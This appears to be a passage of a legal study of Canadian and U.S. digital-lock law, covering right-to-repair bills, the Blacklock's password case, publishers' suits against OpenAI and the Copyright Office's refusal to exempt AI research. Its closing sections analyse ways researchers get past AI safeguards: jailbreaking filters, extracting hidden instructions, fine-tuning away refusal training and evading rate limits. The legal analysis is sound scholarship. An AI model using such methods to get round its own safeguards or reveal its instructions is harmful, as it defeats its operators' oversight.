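The 2012 exceptions did not mention repair either. Manufacturers often lock the software they now put in products such as tractors, cars and printers. That software is a copyrighted work, so a farmer who bypassed the lock to fix her own tractor was violating paragraph (a). In the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2024), Patrick Blanar, the official in charge of copyright policy at the industry department, told senators the ban was meant to protect creative works and their distribution. Senator Colin Deacon said manufacturers were using what he called "the Napster amendments", after the music-sharing service, to protect themselves from competition.

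Members of Parliament had tried to legalise repair, and their early bills also covered the tools for it. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-272* (2021) would have let people break a lock on software to diagnose, maintain or repair a product, and let others make, import and provide tools for doing so. It did not become law. In February 2022, Wilson Miao, a Liberal, introduced a similar bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-244* (2022), which also had an exception for tools.

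The committee removed the tool exception. Andy Fillmore, also a Liberal, moved the amendment to remove it on the ground that the exception would breach the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), a trade agreement in force since 2020. Blanar explained the department's reasoning in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #59 for Industry, Science and Technology*. CUSMA requires bans on breaking locks and on services and devices for breaking them. Repair is not among its seven specific exceptions, so it has to fit under a catch-all provision, which allows exceptions only to the ban on breaking locks.

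Brian Masse of the NDP said the government was "essentially gutting the bill". He didn't dispute Blanar's reading of the agreement, but he thought Canada was too timid about trade when the United States favoured its own producers in many ways. Jeremy Patzer, a Conservative, said the original bill was meant to let a repair shop import a device to get the information needed to fix a tractor. He asked why American states could pass repair laws without breaching the same agreement. Blanar replied that the US federal exceptions also only remove a barrier, and that some states go further by making manufacturers supply parts and manuals.

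By 22 March 2023 the parties had agreed to accept the amendment, and the committee adopted it within minutes, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2023). The bill received royal assent on 7 November 2024. Under the Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Copyright Act (diagnosis, maintenance and repair)* (2024), a person can break an access control only to maintain or repair a product, which includes diagnosing faults. The locked work must form part of the product. People can do this for themselves or for someone else, provided they don't infringe copyright.

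The exception applies to every kind of product, from phones to combine harvesters. In the United States, officials consider exceptions for particular kinds of product every three years. Some members worried about the condition on infringement, and one asked whether it made repair impossible. Blanar said it did not, according to openparliament.ca. A repairer could not copy and distribute a tractor's software, but could fix the tractor as long as the software licence stayed with the user.

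The limits of "maintenance" are less clear. The law firm Lavery, in *Bill C-244*, asks whether it would include replacing the software of a connected device that a new security standard had made obsolete. Lavery calls the law a small step towards a right to repair, and Blanar told the Senate of Canada that the bill removed only one of many barriers. Manufacturers may no longer be able to sue a repairer for breaking a lock, but they can still void a warranty if its terms allow it.

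### Bill C-294 and interoperability

Patzer's own bill, C-294, became law on the same day. It began with farm machinery. Honey Bee, a Canadian company, makes headers, the parts at the front of a combine that cut the crop, to fit other companies' combines. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #64 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Patzer told the committee that John Deere had split the controller of one combine between the machine and its header, and that this shut out rival headers.

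Blanar replied that the existing law already covered this example, because the combine and the header each contained part of a program, and making two programs work together had been lawful since 2012. The old exception did not cover a device with no program of its own, such as a header that carries only a serial number for the combine to check. The Government of Canada's new text fills this gap by allowing a person to break a lock to make a program, or the device containing it, work with "any other computer program, device or component".

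The new text also no longer requires a person to own the program or have a licence for it, only to have "lawfully obtained" it. Under the old requirement, Honey Bee would have had to buy the machines it wanted to fit, and Patzer mentioned 70 models at about $1 million each, or about $70 million. In Blanar's view, a farmer can now lend Honey Bee her combine and the company can work on it. Patzer was not fully satisfied, because Honey Bee sells in 27 countries and some of the combines it needs to fit are never sold in North America.

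The government also persuaded the committee not to limit part of the exception to manufacturers. Blanar gave the example of a farmer who switches to a new brand of combine and wants to keep using his old headers. A neighbour who has already solved the problem should be able to help him, even though the neighbour is not a manufacturer.

The final text may not fully protect that neighbour. Bill C-294 widened the exception for breaking the lock, but the exceptions for services and tools still cover only making one program work with another. If the old header contains no program, a neighbour who offers to get round the lock may be providing a service that paragraph (b) forbids. He could argue that his service is mainly fitting a header. A company that sold a device to get round the lock would find that argument harder to make, because unlocking would be the device's main purpose.

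### Permission without a tool

Repair is worse off than interoperability because the repair exception does not cover tools. If a farmer's tractor stops with an error message, she may have to get past a lock to read the fault. Since November 2024 she has been allowed to break the lock, but she needs a program to do it, and making, supplying or importing one is still illegal, even if she writes it herself.

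Her lawful purpose doesn't help. The exception lifts the ban on circumventing for repair, but unlocking a tractor to repair it still meets the definition of circumvention. A program designed mainly to unlock tractors for repair is therefore designed mainly for circumvention, and paragraph (c) forbids it even if every customer is a farmer with a broken tractor.

She could take the tractor to an independent mechanic, since the exception allows people to break locks for others. No exception covers the mechanic's service, but he can reasonably argue that the service is primarily for repair, so paragraph (b) may not apply. He still needs a tool, and he has no more right than she does to make or import one.

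Some tools may be legal anyway. A diagnostic computer that gets past a lock as just one of its many functions could pass the three tests in paragraph (c) if its maker did not advertise that function. The repair exception also helps someone who already has a suitable tool, because the Act doesn't forbid using one for a permitted purpose. And a manufacturer would gain little by suing one farmer. But a farmer who writes her own program could face statutory damages, because the rule against claiming them from people who act for private purposes covers breaking locks but not making tools.

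Commercial suppliers run the greatest risk, as the Nintendo award shows. If a device unlocked the software in 40 models of tractor, and a court treated each program as a separate work, the maximum statutory damages would be 40 × $20,000, or $800,000. A small company might well decide not to sell the device. That would leave the exception mostly to people who can make their own tools and are willing to ignore paragraph (c).

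A ban on bypassing AI safeguards would create the same problem if it exempted researchers but outlawed the software they use. A large company could build its own test software under its own authority, but a small university group would depend on software shared by others. Canada's security testing exception mostly avoids this problem because it covers suppliers as well as testers. Parliament evidently knew how to write such an exception, and only the trade agreement kept it from writing one for repair.

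Another solution is to require manufacturers to provide access. Blanar told senators that Quebec had passed a law requiring manufacturers to provide the parts, repair services and information needed to maintain or repair their goods. A farmer who can get diagnostic information from the manufacturer does not need a circumvention tool to obtain it. This approach keeps the ban on circumvention tools, but it depends on manufacturers cooperating and on someone enforcing the requirement.

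### Cabinet's power to act sooner

The two bills received assent twelve years to the day after the lock ban took effect. During the debate on C-244, the Conservative member Ryan Williams complained that changing an exception written into the Act would always take another bill, and suggested letting a minister or cabinet decide instead. Cabinet had held such a power since 2012, under section 41.21. The power covers only paragraph (a), but so does the repair exception, so cabinet could have legalised the same repairs at any time in those twelve years.

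Cabinet could perhaps have dealt with tools as well, because a separate power in section 41.21 lets it exclude a class of locks from the whole of section 41.1, including the bans on services and tools. It must first conclude that applying the section would "unduly restrict competition in the aftermarket sector" in which the lock is used. Aftermarkets cover things people buy after the main product, such as repairs and spare parts, so locked tractors look like a natural case. Since 2020, officials would presumably have objected that lifting the tool ban breached CUSMA, but that agreement was not in force for the first eight years of the ban.

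It is unclear whether cabinet has ever used either power. It had evidently not used them to legalise repair in general by October 2024, when Miao told senators that consumers still ran a "huge risk" of being sued for fixing their own products. Farmers supported repair and, according to Senator Deacon, the House of Commons had voted for it unanimously. Researchers who need a new exception are a smaller group with less political influence.

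## Blacklock's Reporter v. Canada: does fair dealing survive a lock?

If Parliament and cabinet do not make an exception for fair dealing, the only other way to get one is to persuade a judge that the Copyright Act already contains it. In May 2024 a Federal Court judge largely accepted that argument in a dispute over a $148 news subscription. The Federal Court of Appeal set aside his judgment in March 2026, but on grounds unrelated to copyright.

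### One password for Parks Canada

Blacklock's Reporter is an Ottawa news site that covers the federal government. Most of its articles are open only to subscribers, who log in with a password. According to the Federal Court's decision in *1395804 Ontario Ltd v. Attorney General of Canada* (2024), a media relations officer at Parks Canada, which runs the national parks, bought a subscription on 18 September 2013 using the agency's credit card and email address. The site sold only one kind of subscription.

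The officer, Genevieve Patenaude, did not read the terms and conditions, which barred a single subscriber from distributing articles. The home page mentioned them in small type at the bottom, and buyers did not have to click to accept them. After she paid, an automatic email invited institutions that wanted to share articles in-house to ask about "custom bulk rates". Patenaude took this to mean sharing outside the agency.

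Parks Canada wanted to see what Blacklock's was publishing about it and to correct any errors. Its officials circulated 15 articles about the agency among colleagues who might help with a reply. They also shared the password, though the evidence did not show how widely.

Blacklock's thought the agency should have paid for an institutional subscription. Hugh Stephens explains in *Blacklock's Reporter (BR) v Attorney General for Canada (AGC)* (2026), a blog post defending the publisher, that it charges institutions by the number of users. Blacklock's made access to information requests to find out how many officials were reading its articles, and Stephens writes that some agencies had thousands of readers. It then sued several departments and agencies for copyright infringement. The government accused it of "copyright trolling", or using the threat of lawsuits to make money, but the court disregarded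 the accusation for lack of evidence.

Blacklock's lost its test case against the Department of Finance in 2016. A subscriber outside the government had emailed two articles to the department, where six officials read them. Justice Robert Barnes found that this was fair dealing. But the officials never had a password, so the ruling did not settle whether sharing one breaks a digital lock.

The Parks Canada case was next, but by 2020 Blacklock's wanted to drop it and pursue a different one. The government wanted a ruling it could use in all the cases. On Sunday 5 July 2020, the Attorney General served a counterclaim asking for ten declarations, which are a court's formal statements of the law between two parties. Blacklock's discontinued its lawsuit the next day. The counterclaim survived because it had been served first, so Blacklock's had to keep litigating.

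### Justice Roy's reasoning

Justice Yvan Roy began with the Supreme Court's 2004 ruling that fair dealing is a user's right. He therefore expected Parliament to use clear words if it wanted to take the right away.

Roy readily found that Parks Canada's use was fair. Checking articles for errors counted as research, as it had in the Finance case. The agency had paid for its subscription and had not hacked the site. It shared a few articles with officials who needed them for their work, and it gained no commercial advantage. He added that large-scale distribution might not qualify, and that he was not approving general media monitoring by government.

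The government asked Roy to strike out the parts of the terms and conditions that did not match what Patenaude thought she was buying. He refused, because she was an experienced buyer and could have clicked on the link. But he agreed with Barnes that the terms were ambiguous, since they banned distribution in one paragraph and seemed to allow it for "personal, non-commercial use" in another. Both judges resolved the ambiguity against Blacklock's, which had written the terms, and read the terms as allowing any non-commercial use.

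Barry Sookman, a lawyer who writes about copyright, attacked this part of the judgment in *Understanding subscription licenses, fair dealing and legal protection for TPMs in Canada* (Sookman, 2024). He called the decision "riddled with mistakes" and argued that Roy found the terms binding and then decided the case as if they were not. The ambiguity partly answers this objection, but Roy also relied on Patenaude's not knowing the terms, which is hard to reconcile with holding her agency to them.

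Roy then considered whether a password is a digital lock. A digital lock must be "effective", and after comparing the English and French versions of the Act he took this to mean that it produces its intended result with some certainty. Neither side had called an expert to explain how the site's password worked, and the managing editor of Blacklock's admitted under cross-examination that he didn't know. Roy therefore left the question open. Smart & Biggar's *Fair dealing may override prohibitions on technological protection measure circumvention* reports that he ruled that a password is not a digital lock, but the judgment does not go that far.

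In Roy's view, a paywall is part of a business model and the result of a technology, so it is not the technology that the Act protects. This distinction may not matter much in practice, because some piece of software blocks readers who have not logged in, and a publisher with a good expert witness could identify that software as the lock.

Roy held that even if the password was a lock, Parks Canada had not circumvented it. The agency had bought the password and used it as intended, to open articles. He wrote that using it this way "can hardly be the circumvention of itself".

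That is convincing for Patenaude but less so for her colleagues. The Act's definition of circumvention depends on whether the copyright owner has authorised the person's actions, and Blacklock's would say that it had authorised only one subscriber. In the Nintendo case, the same court held that a person can "avoid" a lock without damaging it, which could cover a colleague who logs in with a borrowed password. Roy did not work through how the owner's authority applies to each person who uses a shared password, a problem that United States courts have also faced. He treated the agency's use as lawful because the agency had bought the only subscription on offer and the limits on sharing were unclear. An organisation would have a weaker case if it shared a password in breach of clear terms that its staff had clicked to accept.

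### Can the lock ban restrict fair dealing?

Because Roy found no circumvention, he did not need to decide whether fair dealing could excuse it. He discussed the question anyway because CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, had joined the case to argue it. The publisher's lawyers argued that letting fair dealing excuse circumvention would disregard Parliament's clear direction. They also argued that the conditions attached to the existing exceptions showed that Parliament was reluctant to reward anyone who had not acquired a work properly.

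Roy sided with CIPPIC, for several reasons:

- The Act gives owners their remedies for circumvention "subject to this Act". He read these words as preserving the Act's overall scheme, including fair dealing.
- The lock ban is in the part of the Act that deals with remedies for infringement, and fair dealing does not infringe.
- The Supreme Court had said in 2004 that a library can rely on fair dealing even though the Act also gives libraries an exception of their own. By the same logic, he thought, the special exceptions for breaking locks do not displace fair dealing.
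- Parliament knew in 2012 how the courts had balanced the rights of owners and users, and would have been explicit if it meant to upset that balance.

He adopted CIPPIC's view that the ban is meant to give owners an additional remedy when someone infringes copyright online. On that view, an owner cannot use a lock to defeat fair dealing, and the critics of Bill C-11 were wrong to think the ban nullified it.

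Roy's conclusion is attractive but hard to reconcile with a ban that does not mention infringement. "Subject to this Act" could refer only to the provisions that limit damages. And if fair dealing for research already excused circumvention, the encryption research exception would be almost pointless, because a cryptographer could rely on fair dealing and ignore the exception's conditions. Roy wrote that he found no clear signal in the Act's history, but he did not mention that in 2012 the committee and the House rejected amendments that would have tied the ban to infringement. Judges are cautious about drawing conclusions from rejected amendments, but these are hard to explain if the Act already contained that link.

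The best argument for Roy's reading of the ban may be constitutional. In 2012, Pierre Dionne Labelle questioned whether Parliament has the constitutional power to regulate locks without any connection to copyright. Roy saw no need to consider that objection, but a court that took it seriously could avoid it by reading the ban as he did.

Roy described the case before him as "a very narrow scenario", and his reading would not have helped everyone who breaks a lock for a fair purpose. He warned that how a person obtains access matters, and that descrambling a signal or decrypting a communication could make fair dealing "very difficult to establish successfully". A critic who decrypts a film disc to take a clip could not have relied on his judgment even while it stood.

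### The appeal

The formal result was narrower still. Roy declared only that Parks Canada's use of the password was fair dealing in the circumstances, and that lawfully acquiring and using a password is not circumvention, even if a password counts as a lock.

Blacklock's appealed and asked for rulings on copyright, including whether its paywall was a lock. The three appeal judges instead raised a point that neither side had covered in its written arguments. Under a 2016 Supreme Court decision, a court can grant a declaration only if it has "practical utility", meaning it will settle a live dispute between the parties. In *1395804 Ontario Ltd. v. Attorney General of Canada*, the Federal Court of Appeal's decision of 19 March 2026, Justice Wyman Webb held that neither declaration met this test.

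The declaration on fair dealing depended on the details of how Parks Canada had bought its subscription, and Blacklock's was no longer suing over that. Webb doubted that the declaration would help in a case about another department's purchase. He thought the declaration on passwords was too general to settle anything, because if using a password is authorised, it follows that the law should not prohibit it. The court set aside both declarations and dismissed the government's motion.

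Webb's word "authorized" may prove important because it is stricter than Roy's earlier "licit", which could cover officials who borrowed a colleague's password. If later courts ask whether the copyright owner authorized each user, sharing a password will be riskier than Roy's judgment suggested.

| Question | Justice Roy in 2024 | After the 2026 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Was Parks Canada's use fair dealing? | Yes, in a declaration | Declaration set aside; the appeal court did not say whether he was right |
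| Is using a lawfully acquired password circumvention? | No, in a declaration | Declaration set aside; the appeal court thought it obvious that authorised use is not circumvention |
| Is a password a digital lock? | Left open for lack of evidence | Open |
| Is a paywall a digital lock? | No, in his reasons only | Open; the appeal court neither endorsed nor criticised his comment |
| Can the lock ban restrict fair dealing? | No, in his reasons only | Open; the appeal court did not discuss it |

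No binding Canadian ruling establishes that fair dealing excuses circumvention, and no appeal court has rejected that defence. The closest thing to a contrary decision is a 2015 Ontario small claims ruling in Blacklock's case against the Canadian Vintners Association. According to Smart & Biggar, the court treated a password as a lock and held that fair dealing was unavailable. Small claims rulings do not bind other courts. A further appeal in the Parks Canada case would need the Supreme Court's permission, which is unlikely because the dispute is already over.

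### What the 2024 reasoning is still worth

Michael Geist, the law professor who argued in 2012 for linking the ban to infringement, thinks Blacklock's gained very little. He wrote in *Win, Lose or Draw?* (2026) that the appeal court "has not disturbed a word" of Roy's reasoning, and that government lawyers can use it as a roadmap in the publisher's other lawsuits. He suggests Blacklock's may be worse off than before it sued Parks Canada, because no such analysis existed then. CIPPIC's *Blacklock's Appeal Decided on Mootness* (2026) describes Roy's analysis as "intact but non-binding".

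Stephens calls the appeal a "real and substantive" victory for copyright owners. In his view the court nullified Roy's conclusions, and Blacklock's is free to pursue its other cases. Kevin Siu, a lawyer whose analysis Geist discusses, goes further and thinks the appeal judges were sceptical of Roy's findings. His basis is Webb's statement that nothing in the appeal judgment endorsed or criticised the comment about paywalls. Geist replies that judges write such sentences to keep a question open. Geist is surely right, since Webb disclaimed criticism as plainly as endorsement.

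In 2024 Stephens had also denied that Roy's judgment let anyone break a lock for fair dealing. He argued that Roy had decided only that sharing a lawfully obtained password did not break a lock, a result Stephens disagreed with. His reading accurately describes the declarations but leaves out much of the reasoning, in which Roy expressly agreed with CIPPIC that the lock provisions "do not apply to restrain fair dealing".

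The two camps differ less in practice than their language suggests. A lawyer can still cite Roy's reasons, and a judge can still find them persuasive or ignore them. Even if his judgment had survived, it would not have strictly bound other Federal Court judges, though they usually follow one another. But non-binding reasons offer little comfort to an archive that wants to open a locked disc, because the judgment they supported no longer stands and the statute's wording favours the opposite reading.

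### The news publishers' claim against OpenAI

An Ontario court may have to decide these questions next. On 28 November 2024, a group of Canadian news companies, including the Toronto Star, Postmedia, The Globe and Mail and CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI for copying their articles to develop the models behind ChatGPT. In Toronto Star Newspapers' *Statement of Claim* (2024), they plead circumvention as a separate wrong alongside copyright infringement, breach of contract and unjust enrichment.

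Roy's reasoning matters here because of that separation. Under his reasoning, if a court found that copying articles to train a model was fair dealing, that finding would also defeat the circumvention claim. If he was wrong, OpenAI could win on copying and still owe damages for bypassing the locks on the articles. The law firm Smart & Biggar expects the relationship between fair dealing and locks to be especially critical in judging the legal risks of AI training.

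The publishers say that OpenAI got past their account and subscription restrictions. They also rely on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated programs should not visit. A program can ignore the file, so it would probably not be a lock on Roy's understanding of "effective". The Nintendo ruling helps the publishers more, because the court accepted measures that did not prevent copying, but those measures did control which games a console would run. If a court held that robots.txt was a lock, digital-lock law would protect a written instruction that works only when a program follows it, which is also how some AI safeguards work.

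The publishers could also have difficulty proving that OpenAI circumvented their subscription restrictions. Most of the restricted sites let visitors read a limited number of articles without an account, so the publishers would have to show that OpenAI exceeded that limit. They also acknowledge that some of the articles may have come from other websites, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Copying an article from an open archive does not break a lock on the newspaper's own site. CIPPIC's *The AI Copyright Conundrum* criticises the publishers for giving no concrete facts to show how they know that OpenAI bypassed their restrictions. The publishers answer that only OpenAI knows exactly how and where it obtained the articles.

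The sums are potentially enormous. The publishers ask for either actual damages and profits or statutory damages of up to $20,000 per work, and they count at least 10.65 million works that they own or exclusively license. At the maximum rate:

10,650,000 works × $20,000 = $213 billion.

No court is likely to award anything close to that, and the publishers ask in the alternative for whatever amount the court considers just. But the calculation shows what can happen when a rule written for people who unlock films and games is applied to someone who copies a large part of the web.

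So far the courts have ruled only on whether Ontario can hear the case. OpenAI argued that a United States court should hear it. In November 2025 Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court ruled that the case could go ahead in Ontario against six OpenAI companies, according to *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*, a page by the publishers' lawyers, Lenczner Slaght. Sookman (2025) points out that she did not decide whether the Canadian Copyright Act applies to what OpenAI did. The Canadian Press, one of the plaintiffs, reports in *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) that the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026.

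Several of the same publishers have since sued Anthropic in Ontario for using their articles to develop its model Claude, as Karadeglija reported in *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026). Neither lawsuit is certain to produce a ruling on locks, because the parties may settle or a court may end the claim early. On 24 November 2026 the Federal Court struck out the statement of claim in a proposed class action against Meta over AI training, according to Sookman (2026).

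## The request to exempt AI research from United States lock law

In Canada, someone who needs a new exception to the lock ban has to wait for Parliament, cabinet or a judge. The United States reviews its ban every three years, and anyone can ask for an exemption. In the review that began in 2023, a petitioner asked for an exemption to let researchers bypass the safeguards on AI models. In October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the request, largely because it doubted that lock law applied to the research.

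### Section 1201 and the three-yearly review

The American lock ban is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the WIPO treaties. Like Canada's ban, it forbids breaking access controls but not copy controls, bans tools for breaking either kind of lock, and defines circumvention in almost the same words. It is more exact than Canada's law about what counts as an access control. A measure qualifies if, in the ordinary course of its operation, it requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password meets this test because the user has to supply information before the work opens.

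Section 1201 has permanent exemptions for purposes such as encryption research, security testing and reverse engineering. A House committee worried that the ban would still undermine fair use, and Congress added the review, which the committee called a "fail-safe". Unlike the Canadian cabinet's power to add exceptions, the American review takes place whether or not the government of the day wants it, and petitioners get a reasoned answer.

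The last completed review took 16 months. The Copyright Office invites petitions, groups them into classes, takes three rounds of written comments and holds hearings. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The Register then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides.

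Supporters of an exemption have to show four things:

1. The class includes at least some works protected by copyright.
2. The use they want to make of those works is likely to be lawful under copyright law.
3. The lock ban is what hinders that use.
4. The harm is substantial, and is either happening already or likely within three years.

The standard of proof is "more likely than not", which speculation and isolated cases do not meet. If it is unclear whether a use is lawful, the Register does not give supporters the benefit of the doubt. She weighs five factors when judging harm, including the ban's effect on criticism and research and the effect of circumvention on the market for the works.

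The first review, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and the U.S. Copyright Office recommended more than two dozen in 2024. Two of the 2024 exemptions cover people whom Canadian law does not exempt. The critic who wants thirty seconds of film from an encrypted disc could probably decrypt the disc in the United States if her video was noncommercial. The linguist who wants to compare the vocabulary of a thousand locked e-books could break the locks if he worked at a nonprofit university that owned the copies and kept them secure.

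Each exemption lasts three years and lapses unless somebody asks for its renewal. In 2024, nobody asked to renew the one that let people with physical disabilities break locks on video games to use alternative controllers, so it lapsed. Exemptions also lift only the ban on breaking locks and leave the tool ban in place, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register. Canada's cabinet power has the same gap. NTIA (2024) warned in its recommendations to the Register that the tool ban could make exemptions worthless in practice. Nor can an exemption release anyone from a contract or another statute, a limit that mattered a great deal for AI researchers.

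### Who asked and who objected

The petitioner, Jonathan Weiss, wanted to exempt people who bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He did not propose legal wording or take part in the hearings, so other supporters largely shaped the request. They included HackerOne, a company that organises outside testing of computer systems; two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy; and Kevin Klyman and other academic researchers.

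These supporters widened the request from bias to "trustworthiness", which also covered sexual or infringing output and the impersonation of real people. They explained that an existing exemption for good-faith security research might not protect them. A model that discriminates by race when it helps decide who gets housing has a serious fault, but not obviously a security flaw.

The academics also relied on an open letter with more than 350 signatories, which called on AI companies to protect independent testing. Senator Mark Warner and the Department of Justice's computer crime section wrote to the Office about the value of the research. NTIA supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research, but it doubted that several of the safeguards fell under section 1201 and asked the Office to say so plainly if it agreed.

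Three groups objected: ACT | The App Association, a software trade association; the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of creative industry groups called Joint Creators II. They said the proposal was far too broad because it would have covered programs on any device "on which an AI system operates". The disc licensors pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions. They also said that policymakers were still working on rules for AI, and that an exemption should not be used to create new law indirectly.

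The opponents' most effective objection was that supporters had not shown which digital locks they needed to break. In the opponents' view, terms of service stopped the research, and the review could not change those. To win an exemption, researchers therefore had to argue that their work probably broke the law, while groups that normally defend locks argued that it probably did not.

### Research that would probably be fair use

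The Register, Shira Perlmutter, first narrowed the request to good-faith trustworthiness research on programs that form part of generative AI systems, and only on hosted models. Nearly all of the supporters' evidence was about hosted models, and they had not identified any research on open-weight models that the law had hindered.

She also dropped a condition in the supporters' proposal that limited circumvention to their own devices or to computer systems whose owner or operator agreed. The supporters were complaining that providers did not agree, so an exemption that depended on the provider's consent, like Canada's security testing exception, would have been useless to them. They had apparently copied the condition from the security research exemption without noticing the problem.

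The requirement that the class include copyrighted works caused little difficulty. A hosted AI system contains several programs, such as those that display the chat window and count a user's requests, and copyright probably protects at least some of them. It was less clear whether copyright protects the model itself, or whether a person who types into a chatbot gains access to the model in the legal sense. Perlmutter called the evidence on this thin and left the matter open.

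She largely sided with the researchers on fair use. She doubted that a provider would have even a prima facie claim, one that succeeds unless the defendant has an answer to it. If a provider did have one, she thought all four fair use factors would favour the research. The supporters had argued that a study of bias produces new information about a program and does not replace it, that program code is more functional than creative, that researchers reproduce very little of it, and that a research paper does not compete with a chatbot. Joint Creators II replied that circumvention could expose films and games to copying, but that concern mostly disappeared once she limited the request to hosted AI models.

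A damaging study may drive customers away from a provider. In its general advice on the review, NTIA urged the Office not to count harm to a company's reputation, because people often want exemptions in order to criticise.

Under Justice Roy's reasoning in the Blacklock's case, a finding that the research was fair would have settled the matter. In the American review, that finding met only the second of the four requirements, and the supporters still had to show that section 1201 was the obstacle to the research.

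### The providers' control of their services

Perlmutter found that it was not. The supporters had complained that providers suspended accounts, blocked payment cards, limited how much a researcher could buy, changed or withdrew models in the middle of a study, and withheld information about which model was running. A provider can do all of this even to a researcher who has an exemption. Longpre and colleagues, whose paper the supporters relied on, acknowledged that legal protection does not stop account suspensions.

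The point is correct, but it does not justify a refusal by itself, because research can face two obstacles at once. Some researchers may accept the risk of losing an account but not the risk of a federal lawsuit, and an exemption would help them. NTIA similarly argued that user agreements did not defeat the request, since breaking an agreement may have milder consequences for a researcher than violating section 1201. The refusal therefore depended mainly on Perlmutter's other finding, that the research probably did not involve circumvention.

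### The safeguards one by one

A login system is a true access control, and a person who hacked into one could violate section 1201. But the exemption's supporters described researchers who signed in with valid credentials and then broke the terms of service. Most federal trial courts that have considered the point have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user lacks permission to use them. On this view, a login only checks whether a password works, so a user who supplies a working password has not bypassed it.

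These decisions go further than Justice Roy did in Canada. He relied partly on Parks Canada having bought its password and on the terms being unclear, whereas the American courts have accepted even deception. The Canadian appeal court has since remarked that "authorized" use of a password is lawful, so a researcher who signs in against the provider's wishes may well be safer in the United States than in Canada.

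Perlmutter concluded that a rate limit does not meet the statutory definition of an access control, because it requires the user to stop supplying information for a while, whereas a password requires the user to supply it. NTIA reached the same conclusion because a rate limit takes effect only after the user has access. Perlmutter also thought that researchers who spaced out their requests were complying with the limit, and she noted that OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. She also cited a 2016 ruling that measures blocking some internet traffic did not control access to a website that remained open to visitors from elsewhere.

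A user does not need a key or any other special information to get past a filter. Perlmutter observed that a nearly endless variety of messages will pass an input filter and produce an answer that passes the output filter. The statute requires a "process" to stand between the user and the work. Even if a filter's inspection of each message is a process, as a provider might argue, a user whose message is blocked has the same access to the service as before. The disc licensors had similarly argued that overcoming a safeguard gives a user no more access to the underlying work.

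Even if filters did control access, she doubted that the researchers were circumventing them. The system handles a jailbreaking message like any other. The message may defeat the filter's purpose, but it does not disable or bypass the filter itself.

This second argument is weaker than the first, and it might fail in Canada. The game copiers in the Nintendo case circumvented a lock by resembling genuine game cards, and a provider could argue that a jailbreaking message succeeds by resembling an acceptable one. Canada's definition of an access control also lacks the phrase about applying information or a process, so a filter would qualify a little more easily. The provider would still have to show that the filter controlled access to a work.

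**Hidden instructions** steer a model's answers but do not block access to the model, so Perlmutter rejected them as an access control for the same reason she rejected filters. NTIA disagreed with her about models trained not to reveal their hidden instructions. It thought that a researcher who got such a model to reveal them would be circumventing an access control.

NTIA's argument is stronger for extracting hidden instructions than for other jailbreaking, because the instructions are a piece of writing that somebody is trying to keep secret, and the model's training is the supposed lock that protects them. Perlmutter answered only that jailbreaking, as the supporters described it, was unlikely to be circumvention. She did not discuss whether copyright protects hidden instructions, and a court might take NTIA's argument more seriously. A researcher who publishes a provider's hidden instructions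 probably takes a greater risk under section 1201 than one who publishes a study of biased answers.

A user needs no information or special process to reach a model that has had refusal training. The model will also sometimes give a disallowed answer to a person who was not trying to get one, and it would be strange if a user could break a lock without knowing that there was one. People also disagree about which answers a model should refuse. Perlmutter mentioned both the unsought answers and this disagreement as reasons why the line between allowed and disallowed messages is hard to draw.

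**Fine-tuning.** Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own data. This can weaken the model's refusal training, and it looks more like "impairing" a lock than sending a message does, because it changes the model. Perlmutter still thought a claim would face several difficulties. Refusal training was unlikely to be an access control to begin with, and the study the supporters cited had found that customers could weaken it by accident while training a model for harmless purposes. She did not rule on people who fine-tune open-weight models on their own machines, because she had already limited the request to hosted models.

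### Evidence of deterred research

Perlmutter also found little evidence that fear of section 1201 had stopped anyone. The supporters' first example was *Masterkey*, a study that tested jailbreaking on several chatbots. It left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment, partly because Ernie was built for Chinese and partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The suspensions and rate limits clearly restricted the study, but *Masterkey* does not say that legal concerns stopped the researchers from getting round them. It also tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots and did not report any trouble.

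In another example, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce pictures very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney banned Southen twice and changed its terms to threaten "legal action" against users who tried to infringe others' rights. He finished the project anyway and lost his subscription fees. Perlmutter accepted that the bans had made the research harder, but Midjourney had not threatened Southen personally or mentioned section 1201.

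Longpre and colleagues said that section 1201 discouraged research, but they named no project that anyone had abandoned. As signs of a problem, they cited an earlier exemption that security researchers had needed, OpenAI's accusation in a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times had hacked it, and the petition for the AI exemption. None of these shows that the law deterred AI research. OpenAI's accusation was not clearly about section 1201, and the fact that someone filed a petition does not prove its claims.

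Evidence of deterrence is hard to collect because a project that a university's lawyers stop at the planning stage produces no paper. The studies before the Office came from people who went ahead. Perlmutter partly allowed for this, saying that supporters did not always need to produce a threatening letter or a lawsuit. NTIA gave more weight to academics who said that section 1201 worried them apart from the risk of suspension.

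Still, a few signed statements from researchers who had dropped a named project on legal advice would have helped the supporters much more than hundreds of signatures on a letter asking companies to change their policies. Perlmutter's finding seems fair on the evidence she had. It is less convincing as an account of what was actually happening, because she also reasoned that researchers had no "objective basis" for fearing a law that probably did not apply to them. No Register had told them before October 2024 that the law probably did not apply, and NTIA thought the uncertainty itself burdened research.

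### An official reading without an exemption

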